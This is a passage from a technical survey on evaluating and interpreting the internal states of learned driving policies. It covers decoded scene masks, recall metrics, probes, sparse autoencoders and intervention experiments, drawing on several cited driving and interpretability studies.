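Its counterpart, *precision*, is the share of drawn objects that really exist. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats recall as more critical than precision for pedestrians and cyclists, since missing one reduces safety more than a false alarm does.

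*Position error* is the average distance between the drawn and true centres of the objects found. *nuScenes* calculates it with the 2-metre limit. For driving, it helps to report sideways error separately, because a car drawn 1.5 metres too far to one side still counts as found but may appear outside the lane it is blocking.

Recall also needs splitting by distance and by how much of the object the sensors could pick up. Here is an invented example with 300 pedestrians:

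| Pedestrians | Present | Found in the mask | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| in plain view, within 20 m | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| in plain view, beyond 20 m | 130 | 104 | 80% |
| mostly hidden, within 20 m | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| all | 300 | 255 | 85% |

The decoder misses most of the pedestrians who are likely to step out in front of the car, and the total of 85% does not show this.

Perception researchers already split their results by distance and visibility. *OE-BevSeg* (2024) reports the accuracy of vehicle maps by distance from the car, and *Parametric Depth Based Feature Representation Learning for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2023) scores visible and hidden parts of the map separately. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that every labelled object in nuScenes, a dataset of real recordings, has a visibility level.

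Evaluations commonly discard vehicles that no camera can see, as *OE-BevSeg* does for some of its results, but this practice does not suit a latent state with memory. In the junction example, it would remove the pedestrian at the moment the van covers them, which is when the memory matters most. The test should keep hidden road users and separate those the sensors picked up earlier from those they never did, because an encoder can remember only the former.

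Even a detailed recall table gives equal weight to a parked car and a car on a collision course. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car that approaches a junction, fails to detect one vehicle coming from the left, and collides with it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a safety score that accounts for the shrinking distance falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames.

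Other measures weight an error by its consequences. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats an object as missed if the detector overestimates the distance to its nearest surface by more than the planner's safety margin. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates errors by the braking or swerving they require. Either would suit a decoded mask, but the first leaves out hidden objects, so it needs the same correction as the filter above.

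### Two crashes and their masks

Chen and colleagues use decoded masks to diagnose two collisions. In the first, the agent hit another vehicle at a junction, and the decoded mask did not contain that vehicle. They suggest that the low resolution of the sensor images may explain the omission, since the vehicle is hardly visible in the camera image.

The missing box shows that the mask decoder did not draw the vehicle from this latent state, but not why. The images may not have contained the vehicle, the encoder may have dropped it, or the latent state may have held it in a form that the mask decoder failed to use. If the vehicle appears in the lidar image that the other decoder redraws from the same latent state, the encoder kept it and the mask decoder failed to draw it. To test whether image resolution is the cause, an engineer could retrain the agent with sharper images and replay the same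 approach to the junction.

In the second collision, a vehicle was partly in the agent's lane. The decoded mask included the vehicle but showed it in its own lane, where it would not have been in the way. Chen and colleagues suspect that this situation was too rare in the training data, where nearly all vehicles kept to their lanes.

A decoder can fill in details that are common in its training data but missing from the latent state. Suppose the latent state records only that a car is in the next lane, and in 98% of the training scenes with a car there, the car was fully inside the lane. A decoder trained on squared error draws the average of those scenes. The strip where a car would stick out then appears at 2% of full brightness, too faint to notice, so the mask shows a car fully inside its lane. That position comes from the training data, and the latent state may contain nothing precise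 about where the car is.

The same doubt applies to road layouts. If the encoder only recognises places in the one town it was trained on, the decoder could fill in the rest of the map from its weights. Engineers can check for this by decoding unusual scenes, such as a closed lane or a van parked across a lane marking, and seeing whether the mask changes to match.

Neither diagnosis establishes why the car crashed. In the second case, the policy may have been trained on as few examples of badly placed vehicles as the decoder, so the two could have failed independently for lack of training data. An intervention would be needed to test whether the car would have braked with a correct latent state.

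Two examples also can't show how often mask errors precede crashes, or whether the errors are more common then than in drives that went well. Suppose that in 20 of 50 crashes (40%), the vehicle that the car hit is missing from the mask one second before impact. This explains little if vehicles at the same distance are also missing in 40% of the encounters that end safely, but it is a strong lead if they are missing in only 2%.

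### The same input, two separate outputs

The mask's main limit is that it explains how the agent understands the scene but not how it makes decisions. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the model-free training of the policy and planned to look into model-based methods.

A more basic reason is that the policy and the mask decoder are separate networks, and nothing in training requires them to use the same information from the latent state. Two latent states that decode to identical masks can therefore produce different steering, for example if the policy responds to brake lights, which the mask does not represent. The policy can also steer the same way for two states whose masks differ. A world model would not solve this problem, because a policy trained in imagined drives is still separate from the decoder.

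A correct map of the scene can mislead people about what the planner can do. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested a real car whose planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving. On a closed course, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. Its perception system detected the cyclist, and its dashboard had a map of detected objects. But the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based safety system stopped the car each time. Anyone judging by the detections and the safe stops would have wrongly concluded that the planner could avoid cyclists.

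Kenny and colleagues modified the planner so that it chose a path based only on named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The display showed a probability below 1% for that concept, and the safety driver responded by switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

They also tried a simpler version, in which a classifier names concepts alongside an unchanged planner, much as a mask decoder runs alongside a policy. They warn that this version may reflect the planner's reasoning less faithfully, but it gave a useful hint when the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, while the classifier's output suggested that other vehicles were too close. The car set off again after the driver moved it away from the parked vehicles, which supported the classifier's explanation.

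### Later drivers that decode a map

Later reinforcement learning systems produce more detailed maps, but the evidence for the maps' accuracy is weaker. *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) decodes bird's-eye maps from a few randomly chosen frames and judges them by eye. The maps were poor in CARLA when the networks had been trained only on real nuScenes recordings, and became much clearer after fine-tuning in CARLA with reinforcement learning. A map can evidently look bad because the surroundings are unfamiliar to the networks, so an engineer needs to repeat the check whenever the setting changes.

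*ME³-BEV* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on images from six cameras and decodes a map from its visual features. The paper reports that the map agrees well with an overhead camera image on road layout, lane markings and static obstacles. It gives no score for the map, and its list of what the map captures doesn't mention moving vehicles or pedestrians.

A driving policy most needs to avoid hitting other road users. The policy collided in 26% of test episodes in light traffic and 43% in heavy traffic, compared with 81% and 86% for the earlier system used as a baseline. Without recall figures for road users, the map can't help determine how many of these collisions began with a perception error.

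The map also covers only part of the policy's input. That input is the sum of three sets of features, from the cameras, the navigation data, and the state of the car and road, but the decoder receives only the camera features. The simulator supplies information such as speed limits and traffic light states directly, so the decoded map may not help explain why the car ignored a red light.

### Whether the pictures help people predict the car

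A decoded mask could still be useful if it helped people anticipate the car's behaviour. Researchers have tested similar displays on drivers, passengers and remote operators, but mostly by asking them how well they felt they understood the car.

*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 41 people watched a video of a real city drive, with and without coloured overlays on the objects that a network had recognised. Self-rated awareness of the situation rose from 16.6 to 21.0 with the overlays, while trust stayed the same. One participant said the overlay showed how bad the recognition still was.

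*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit. Its 114 participants took the role of remote assistants for cars that had stopped in difficult traffic. One group saw boxes around detected objects, one saw the objects coloured in, one saw both and one saw neither. The groups' average ratings of the car's understandability and predictability were between 3.08 and 3.18 out of 5. Neither these ratings nor situation awareness differed significantly between groups.

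The look of a display can also distort people's judgement. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people who disliked the visualisation also rated the car's abilities lower. Conversely, a crisp mask might make a poor driving policy look competent.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, played spoken explanations to 39 people in a driving simulator, and anxiety rose when the explanations revealed more perception errors. Engineers looking for faults want to see those errors, so a display that suits them may not suit passengers.

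Kenny and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. They showed 120 people videos of three puzzling events from their road tests, with either the concept explanation or a generic statement about how the car had learned. People rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first explanation on a seven-point scale. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 without. The concepts made people doubt a wrong explanation, but the researchers did not ask them to predict what the car would do next.

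*Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) tested how well ten people could predict when an automated car would change lanes. The five who had previewed the autopilot's behaviour had an average timing error, weighted by their confidence, of 0.67, compared with 1.09 for the five who had watched an ordinary driver's-view video. The sample was very small, and the preview showed the car's actions instead of a decoded scene.

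To test directly whether decoded masks help people predict what the car will do, researchers could stop a recorded drive shortly before a decision, show the mask to half the participants, and ask all of them whether the car will brake within two seconds. Some clips should come from drives in which the mask is correct but the car fails to brake. If participants who see the mask do worse on those clips than those who don't, the mask is giving them false confidence.

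## Searching the latent state for traffic concepts

A decoded mask shows only what its designers chose to include, and the 2020 agent's mask leaves out red lights. A probe can test for any fact that somebody can label, even after the policy is trained. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the activations without labels, and people then try to work out what each pattern represents.

### Fitting a probe

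To test whether the latent state contains the fact "there is a pedestrian within 20 metres", an engineer saves latent states from test drives, as for decoded masks, and gives each $z_i$ a label $y_i$ from the simulator's records: 1 if there is such a pedestrian and 0 if not. The software rescales each number in the latent state to mean zero and variance one. *Ridge regression* then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

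$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(w^\top z_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda\,\|w\|^2.$$

The probe outputs "yes" when $w^\top z + b$ exceeds a threshold chosen on the training drives. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. *MotionMEM* (2026), which probes a robot policy, sets $\omega_i$ to give every episode the same total weight, so that long episodes don't dominate. For a fact with several possible values, such as the colour of a light, it fits one regression per value and picks the value with the highest output.

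Plain accuracy is misleading for rare facts. If 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* averages the recall on frames with a pedestrian and the recall on frames without one, so that probe scores 50%. For quantities such as distance or angle, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports the average error in centimetres or degrees, which is easier to judge than an abstract score.

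### Testing on other drives

Frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training frames in the test set. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin for each of 100 drives and labels all of that drive's frames with the result. If the latent states of each drive lie close together, a linear probe with 288 weights can separate the 100 clusters however they are labelled. It would then predict the coin toss almost perfectly on a random test set, but only at chance level on drives left out of training.

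The test set should therefore consist of whole drives, as in *MotionMEM*. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) goes further by training its probes on eight CARLA towns, tuning them on a ninth and testing them on a tenth. Probes would do badly on this test if the latent state only encoded familiar streets.

Testing on new drives doesn't remove a correlation that is present in all the data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 frames show a van at the kerb, and 120 of those also show a pedestrian nearby, compared with only 40 of the other 800. A probe that detects only vans finds 120 of the 160 pedestrians (75%) and correctly answers "no" in 760 of the 840 frames without one (90%). Its balanced accuracy is 83%, although it doesn't detect pedestrians at all. The engineer can expose this by testing only on frames with a van, half of which also have a pedestrian.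 The probe scores 50% on that test.

### What the probe learned by itself

A *control task* keeps the latent states and the fitting procedure but replaces the labels with meaningless ones, most simply by shuffling them. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* trains such a control on the same split of episodes and reports each probe's error relative to the control's.

A stricter control tests whether the probe is relying on memorised streets. The engineer assigns a random "yes" or "no" to every 10-metre stretch of road and uses that label whenever the car is there. The test drives cover the same streets, so the probe can predict these labels only by recognising the place. If it scores 90% on "junction within 20 metres" and 85% on the random labels, its *selectivity*, the difference between the two scores, is only 5 points, and the 90% is weak evidence that the latent state represents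 junctions as such. A small nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also memorise more, which makes the control more important.

The encoder needs a baseline too, because even an untrained network passes on much of its input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted linear probes to DINOv3, an image network, to read the positions of people and animals in artificial scenes. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position with the trained network, but with random weights they still explained 41% for people and 17% for animals. Training made the most difference for small objects, so a probe that finds a distant pedestrian is stronger evidence of what the encoder learned than one that finds a van, which may be little evidence at all.

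A high probe score also doesn't mean the network will plan well. In a two-room navigation task, *LeWorldModel* (2026) matched or beat a rival world model on every probe measure but planned worse.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations $x$, which can be the latent state or a layer inside the policy, and rewrites it as a combination of a few features:

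$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d.$$

The vector $f$ has more entries than $x$, often thousands, and $\mathrm{TopK}$ sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, the pattern the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. The columns form the *dictionary*. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ and uses no traffic labels. The hope, as *Position* (2025) explains, is that a dataset contains many concepts but each image contains only a few.

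A network can store more concepts than it has numbers by giving them overlapping directions. For example, in an activation of two numbers, a pedestrian might add $(1, 0)$, a red light $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and a van $(-0.5, -0.87)$. No single number stands for any of the three, but if one or two are present, a sparse autoencoder with these directions can identify which. If all three are present, they add up to $(0, 0)$, the same as an empty street. The method depends on few concepts being active at once, which may not be true at a busy junction.

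Older versions replace $\mathrm{TopK}$ with a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |f_j|$ in the loss. The penalty shrinks every feature. For one feature of true strength $a$, with a direction of length 1, $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 becomes 0.8 and one of strength 0.2 disappears. $\mathrm{TopK}$ avoids the shrinkage but allows as many features for an empty road as for a crowded crossing.

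It also leaves some features *dead*. Only the selected features affect the reconstruction, so a feature that never makes the top $k$ gets no updates and takes up an unused place in the dictionary. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used "ghost gradients", an extra training signal for features that have stopped activating. It also replaced the activations with their reconstructions and found that the model behaved as before. We could run the same check on a car by letting the policy drive from $\hat x$. If it then brakes later for pedestrians, the dictionary has lost something the policy needs.

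### Why the top examples mislead

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but these inputs don't show how often the feature misses the concept. Suppose 1,000 frames contain a pedestrian and a feature is active in 300 of them. The top 20 frames might all show pedestrians, which would suggest the label "pedestrian", even though the feature misses 70% of the cases. Anyone who used it to check whether the car had detected a pedestrian would get many wrong answers.

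Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in language models. For each feature, they had another language model write ten new texts similar to the ones that activated it, and counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures were not caused by poorly matched texts, since human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

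About 6% of the apparently clear features were unreliable. The overall share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and features that stopped responding when the text was shortened.

One known cause is *absorption*. If the dictionary has a feature for "pedestrian" and another for "pedestrian beside a parked vehicle", activating only the specific one frees one of the $k$ active slots for another feature. The general feature then stays off when a pedestrian is beside a parked vehicle. A larger dictionary has more room for such specific features, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Labelling a set of driving frames and computing the feature's recall, both overall and for half-hidden pedestrians, shows how often the feature misses pedestrians.

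### Eleven concept tests on three driving models

Tao and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of such dictionaries in driving. They used three driving world models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which process camera images and plan the car's path. They froze the models and recorded activations at three layers of each on scenes from NAVSIM. The activations form a grid, with a vector of 2,048 or 3,072 numbers for each patch of the image.

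They trained seven kinds of dictionary: three sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features, and four *block-sparse featurisers* (BSFs), which group directions into 1,024 blocks of four and select whole blocks. A sparse autoencoder feature can vary only in strength, while a block could also record, for example, the angle from which the camera views a car. Their own method, spatialBSF, also lets a block contribute to neighbouring patches, and revises its selection of blocks once after comparing the first reconstruction with the original.

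For the concept tests, they labelled 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in four cities, using maps and object detectors. They chose features and fitted probes on 232 of the images and scored the results on 66 from other drives. There are eleven tasks:

- Four ask whether a single feature or block marks the area covered by cars, by large vehicles, by the road or by traffic lights.
- Five concern relations: whether one vehicle is ahead of another, to its left, in a given lane, in the same lane as another, or both ahead of it and in the same lane.
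- Two concern states: whether a light is red or green, and whether a car is stationary or moving.

The relation and state tasks use linear probes on the complete reconstruction, so they measure what the dictionary preserves but not what any individual feature means.

The table gives averages over the nine places for dictionaries trained on 68,538 scenes. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. The concept index is the average score on the eleven tasks. It has two versions because a block can mark an area either by the strength of its contribution or by how far that contribution points in a fitted direction.

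| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Concept index, strength | Concept index, direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 0.680 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.668 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Relaxed archetypal (features built from real activations) | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Vanilla BSF | 0.751 | 0.577 | 0.581 |
| Grassmannian BSF (perpendicular directions) | 0.744 | 0.587 | 0.593 |
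| spatialBSF | 0.755 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Mixed-rank spatialBSF (one, two or four directions per block) | 0.747 | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The block methods reconstruct better, but each can select 64 blocks per patch, which gives it up to 256 numbers, compared with 64 for a sparse autoencoder.

The dictionary that reconstructs best does not always score highest on concepts. The Matryoshka version reconstructs slightly worse than the plain autoencoder but scores higher on concepts. SpatialBSF has the best reconstruction, but Grassmannian BSF beats it on the direction index. When trained on a smaller set of 800 scenes, spatialBSF again reconstructs best, but its mixed-rank variant leads on both indices. Some of these leads are tiny, such as spatialBSF's 0.0015 on the strength index, and each method was trained only once. Tao and colleagues say that small differences in rank need confirmation on repeated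 runs and new scenes.

An index of 0.59 is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score 0.5 on six of the eleven tasks, which adds 0.27 to the average. On individual tasks, probes of spatialBSF trained on the smaller set identified which vehicle was to the left with a balanced accuracy of 0.95, and whether a car was moving with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best single blocks had F1 scores of 0.65 for marking the road, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights.

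The low score for lights is partly due to the coarse grid. If SimWAM's 21 by 12 patches cover the full 1920 by 1080 pixel image, each patch is about 91 by 90 pixels. For a 20 by 50 pixel light inside one patch, a block that marked only that patch would have an F1 score of only 0.22, because most of the marked area is background.

The results for traffic-light colour show why the choice of layer matters. In DriveWAM, the three sparse autoencoders had an average balanced accuracy of 0.54 at layer 7, 0.80 at layer 15 and 0.56 at layer 23. Layer 7 alone would suggest that the model barely distinguishes red from green. But the test had just 17 lights, five of them red, so one more error on a red light would lower the recall for red by about 20 points. The labels also don't include pedestrians, so the study provides no evidence about the person behind the van.

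### Two avoided crashes

Tao and colleagues also changed individual blocks in SimWAM, in two scenes where its plan hit a truck in simulation. In one scene, they added a direction within the block that best marked cars, which responds to the rears of cars. The car then approached more slowly and missed the truck. In the other, they removed the contribution of a block associated with the road, and the car slowed and took a different path past the truck. Both changes worked with three random seeds.

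The edits were 10.3 times as large as the original activations in one scene and 2.5 times as large in the other. In the scene with the car block, three random directions within the same block failed to prevent the crash, so the choice of direction mattered. But the researchers had selected that direction on another scene because it slowed the car without moving it sideways. It also worked when they applied it outside the part of the image with the truck. The edit may therefore work more by slowing the car directly than by representing a truck ahead.

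The scenes also came from a search, which for SimWAM began with 96 candidate blocks and tried various strengths, directions and image regions. If each block had an independent 3% chance of preventing a given crash by accident, at least one of the 96 would succeed 95% of the time. Even two successes in two randomly chosen scenes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, since $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$.

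In an extended set of 16 crashes from SimWAM and a version of DriveLaW, the selected edits prevented the collision in all three runs for 11 cases. The car also passed every other driving check in all three runs in only six of those cases. The researchers had searched for working edits on these same scenes, too, and the runs were open-loop, as is usual in NAVSIM.

### Few studies of policies trained by reinforcement learning

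There appears to be no published probe or sparse-autoencoder study of a Dreamer-type driving agent. Yang and colleagues point out that engineers can decode DreamerAD's latent states into video to analyse accidents, but decoding has the limits described in the previous section. Most recent evidence comes from networks trained on recorded driving. These include the three world models above and the planners in which Gagvani and colleagues and *Driving the Wrong Way* looked for features with sparse autoencoders.

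The closest exception is *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, in which Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed a policy trained by PPO, the model-free algorithm behind CaRL, in a simulator that starts from recorded traffic scenes. The policy receives exact positions, speeds and road geometry for a single moment, so it has no camera encoder or memory. They excluded scenes with traffic lights.

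The probes predict which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across, another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. The gain is the F1 score of a probe on the network's activations minus that of the same kind of probe on the raw input. For a policy trained on 1,000 scenes, the gain was 0.073 at one second and 0.068 at four. For one trained on 10,000 scenes, it was 0.056 at one second and −0.008 at four. The policy trained on 10,000 scenes nevertheless drove better, with a vehicle collision rate of 2.3%, compared with 6.0% for the policy trained on 1,000.

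The better driver's activations gave the probe no more information about where other cars would be in four seconds than the raw input did. The driver's own future position was much easier to read, with a gain of 0.28 at four seconds. Jeon and colleagues suggest that training shifts the network towards planning its own path and the near future. However, the squares are coarse, and a linear probe would miss information stored nonlinearly. In the policy's few collisions, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong mainly in the last second, so probes may give little warning of a crash.

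They then shifted the activations for other vehicles towards a different predicted position. In 37 of 58 cases, the car's planned path changed as expected. But they read that path with another probe, so the result concerns the network's internal plan and does not show that the steering changed.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed the memory of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They tested the probes on levels that the agent had not seen in training. Some of their concepts depend on what the agent will do, so they collected new data from the agent at each stage of training. A team that keeps training its driving policy would have to do the same, because an old probe describes states that the new policy may no longer visit.

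The procedures should carry over to a Dreamer-type agent with little change, and the simulator makes them easier to apply. A probe can also test memory directly if hidden pedestrians are split, as for decoded masks, into those the sensors detected earlier and those they never detected. If the probe does better on the first group, the latent state has probably stored information about them. If it does equally well on both, it is relying on the van, the place or some other clue.

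The features and scores would not carry over, because a dictionary describes the activations of one network, and another network may store the same concept differently or not at all. The video models must predict everything in view, whereas an agent whose latent state depends partly on the reward is less likely to keep details that don't affect the reward. The 2020 agent represents the whole scene with 288 numbers and has no grid of patches, so an engineer could not test whether a feature marks an area and would probe for distance and bearing instead. In DreamerV3, $z_t$ is already sparse, with one active value out of 32 for each variable, so a sparse autoencoder would be more useful on the memory $h_t$, where information about the hidden pedestrian would have to be stored.

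## Testing whether the policy acts on the concepts

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what the latent state contains. Testing whether the policy acts on it takes an intervention.

### The procedure

Suppose a probe detects the pedestrian behind the van, but the engineer suspects that the car is braking for the van. The engineer can test this in four steps.

1. Write down what each explanation predicts, including roughly how large the change in driving should be.
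2. Change one thing, either in the sensor data or inside the network, and hold everything else fixed. The 2020 agent draws its latent states and actions at random, so both runs need the same random numbers, or the engineer has to average over many runs.
3. Rerun the policy and measure how the driving changes.
4. Make equally large changes to randomly chosen features and compare the effects.

With invented numbers for the car's speed at the crossing, the predictions might be:

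| Change | If the policy responds to the pedestrian | If it responds only to the van |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Remove the pedestrian, keep the van | 7 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Remove the van, keep the pedestrian | 2 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Change random features by the same amount | about 2 m/s | about 2 m/s |

In a simulator, the engineer can delete the pedestrian and render the images again. This tests the encoder and the policy together. To test the policy alone, the engineer edits the latent state, for example along the direction that the probe uses:

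$$z' = z - (\hat w^\top z - m)\,\hat w.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the average of $\hat w^\top z$ over frames without a pedestrian. If $\hat w^\top z$ is 2.1 in the current frame and $m$ is 0.3, the edit moves the latent state by 1.8. The random edits in step 4 also move it by 1.8, but in other directions.

If the edit doesn't change the braking, the policy may still be using information about the pedestrian. The latent state may also encode that information elsewhere, or the probe's direction may have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports the second problem in language models. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect on later layers made edits a median of 17% to 118% more effective, depending on the model, and the probes detected the concepts nearly as well as before.

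With a sparse autoencoder, the engineer can change one feature $f_j$ with direction $d_j$:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)\,f_j\,d_j.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature and $\alpha = 2$ doubles it. To switch on a feature that is zero, the engineer must add a fixed amount instead. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used this edit on policies for robot arms. The edit adds only the change to the original activations, so it preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

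A team that edits an autoencoder's reconstruction has to compare the result with the unedited reconstruction, or it may blame one feature for damage that the autoencoder caused. The reconstruction alone can ruin a policy. Without an autoencoder, the policy OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of attempts. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at a middle layer with their reconstruction, OpenVLA never succeeded, although the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation. In the typical failure, the robot arm almost stopped moving, so the camera image stopped changing and the arm stayed stuck. Another policy, π0.5, still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at every layer they tried.

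For the random comparison, Jin and colleagues used only features that sometimes activate. Features that never activate would have no effect, so including them would make any chosen feature look special. If a chosen feature changes the braking more than each of 99 random features that do activate, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 100.

### Clusters that recover the network's own inputs

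Gagvani and colleagues used both image edits and feature edits on a planner trained on Waymo's recorded drives. The planner takes one front camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds, and a route instruction (left, right or straight). It combines the motion and the instruction into a vector of 384 numbers, adds information from the image in four stages, and produces 50 candidate paths, from which a scoring network picks one. Gagvani and colleagues trained an autoencoder on this vector after each stage, with 384 features, up to 24 of which can be active at once.

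Before editing anything, they looked for groups of features that tend to activate in the same scenes. After the last stage, they found four groups, with 161 features in total. They assigned each scene to the group with the highest average activation and labelled each group with its most common route instruction. This recovered the instruction with 98.3% accuracy.

The figure is weak evidence that the planner understands the scene, because the instruction is one of the network's inputs. The accuracies of 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right also imply that roughly 78% to 89% of scenes were "straight", so always answering "straight" would have been correct that often. Two of the groups divide the straight scenes into slow and fast ones, but speed is an input too.

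Gagvani and colleagues then measured how much the features depend on the image. They ran 9,000 images with each of the three instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one at a steady 5.96 metres per second. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features. Another 18.5% came from interactions, where the effect of the image depends on the instruction or the motion. The remaining 67% came from the instruction and the motion without the image.

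The features contain visual information, but most of their variation comes from the motion history and the instruction. These shares depend on which inputs were chosen. For example, two histories with similar speeds would have lowered the share for motion. Many images were also paired with an instruction that didn't fit the road, such as "left" where there was nowhere to turn.

### A red light that stops the car

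For the image edits, Gagvani and colleagues had a vision-language model propose one change per scene, such as adding a pedestrian where a crosswalk was visible. An image generator then made the change. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images, including 193 with a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. They kept the motion and the instruction fixed, so any change in the chosen path had to come from the image.

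In the example they show, turning the green lights red changed the path from driving on to a full stop. This is direct evidence that the planner can respond to a light, or at least to something that changed with it. They don't report how often the planner stopped across the 193 edits of this kind.

The edits also had side effects. In one image, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If the car's path had changed in that image, the missing cars could have been the cause. Another edit put a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path, so a good planner should not react much.

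They also list visible edits that left the path unchanged as failures of the editing pipeline. But if an added stop sign is clearly visible and the car keeps going, the planner may be at fault. The comparison described next averages over "successful" edits. If these excluded images to which the planner did not react, the features would look more closely tied to the driving than they are.

### Raising one feature at a time

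To test individual features, Gagvani and colleagues took the 64 scenes in which each one was most active. In those scenes, they raised the feature by up to twice its typical spread, decoded the result and measured the change in braking. They compared that change with how the feature responded to the edits that should make the car stop: a light turning red, an added stop sign or an added pedestrian. For example, if a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, raising it should make the car brake harder.

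The directions of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the effects was 0.172. The match rate expected by chance can exceed 50%. Suppose 70% of the features respond positively to the image edits, and 70% increase braking when raised, with no connection between the two. The signs would match in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of cases. A comparison with random features would show how much of the 61% is due to such an imbalance, but the study doesn't include one for steering.

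Observing unedited scenes predicted features' effects on braking about as well as the image edits did. Gagvani and colleagues correlated the activity of each of 270 features with braking in those scenes, then compared the correlation with the effect of raising the feature. The signs matched in 56.7% of cases, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.434. The two comparisons use different sets of features, so they don't show which method is better. For path curvature, observation was misleading, as the signs matched in only 40.3% of cases.

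Some individual features have strong and reliable effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. About 28% of its total measured effect was on other quantities, such as the curvature and sideways position of the path. But Gagvani and colleagues associate this feature's group with fast, straight driving, so anyone who named the feature after its group would probably not have expected it to slow the car.

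They also used the features to choose better among the 50 paths. A small added network that received the features reduced the average position error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. With the original activations instead, the reduction was 2.74%. The planner's own scoring network already receives the vector from the last stage, so this vector evidently contained useful information that the scoring network did not fully use.

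All these tests were open-loop, so the policy's chosen path did not affect the next camera image. We therefore can't tell from them whether a path that begins with slightly harder braking would prevent a collision in closed-loop driving.

### The "car ahead" features

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths and choose the best one. They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage. GTRS is easier to study because it has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions and traffic lights.

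Inserting the autoencoder changed the driving even with no features altered. Without it, GTRS had an EPDMS of 0.524 on NAVSIM, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the chosen autoencoder, which has 256 features, the score fell to 0.496. Other versions of the same type gave scores between 0.418 and 0.552. The highest of these is better than the original planner's score, so an imperfect copy of the activations can raise the score by accident.

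To connect features to heads, Motzkus and Bernhard first used gradients to estimate which features mattered. They then replaced each candidate feature with its average value $\bar z_i$ and measured the effect on each head $h$:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z) - f_h(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)})\big|\Big].$$

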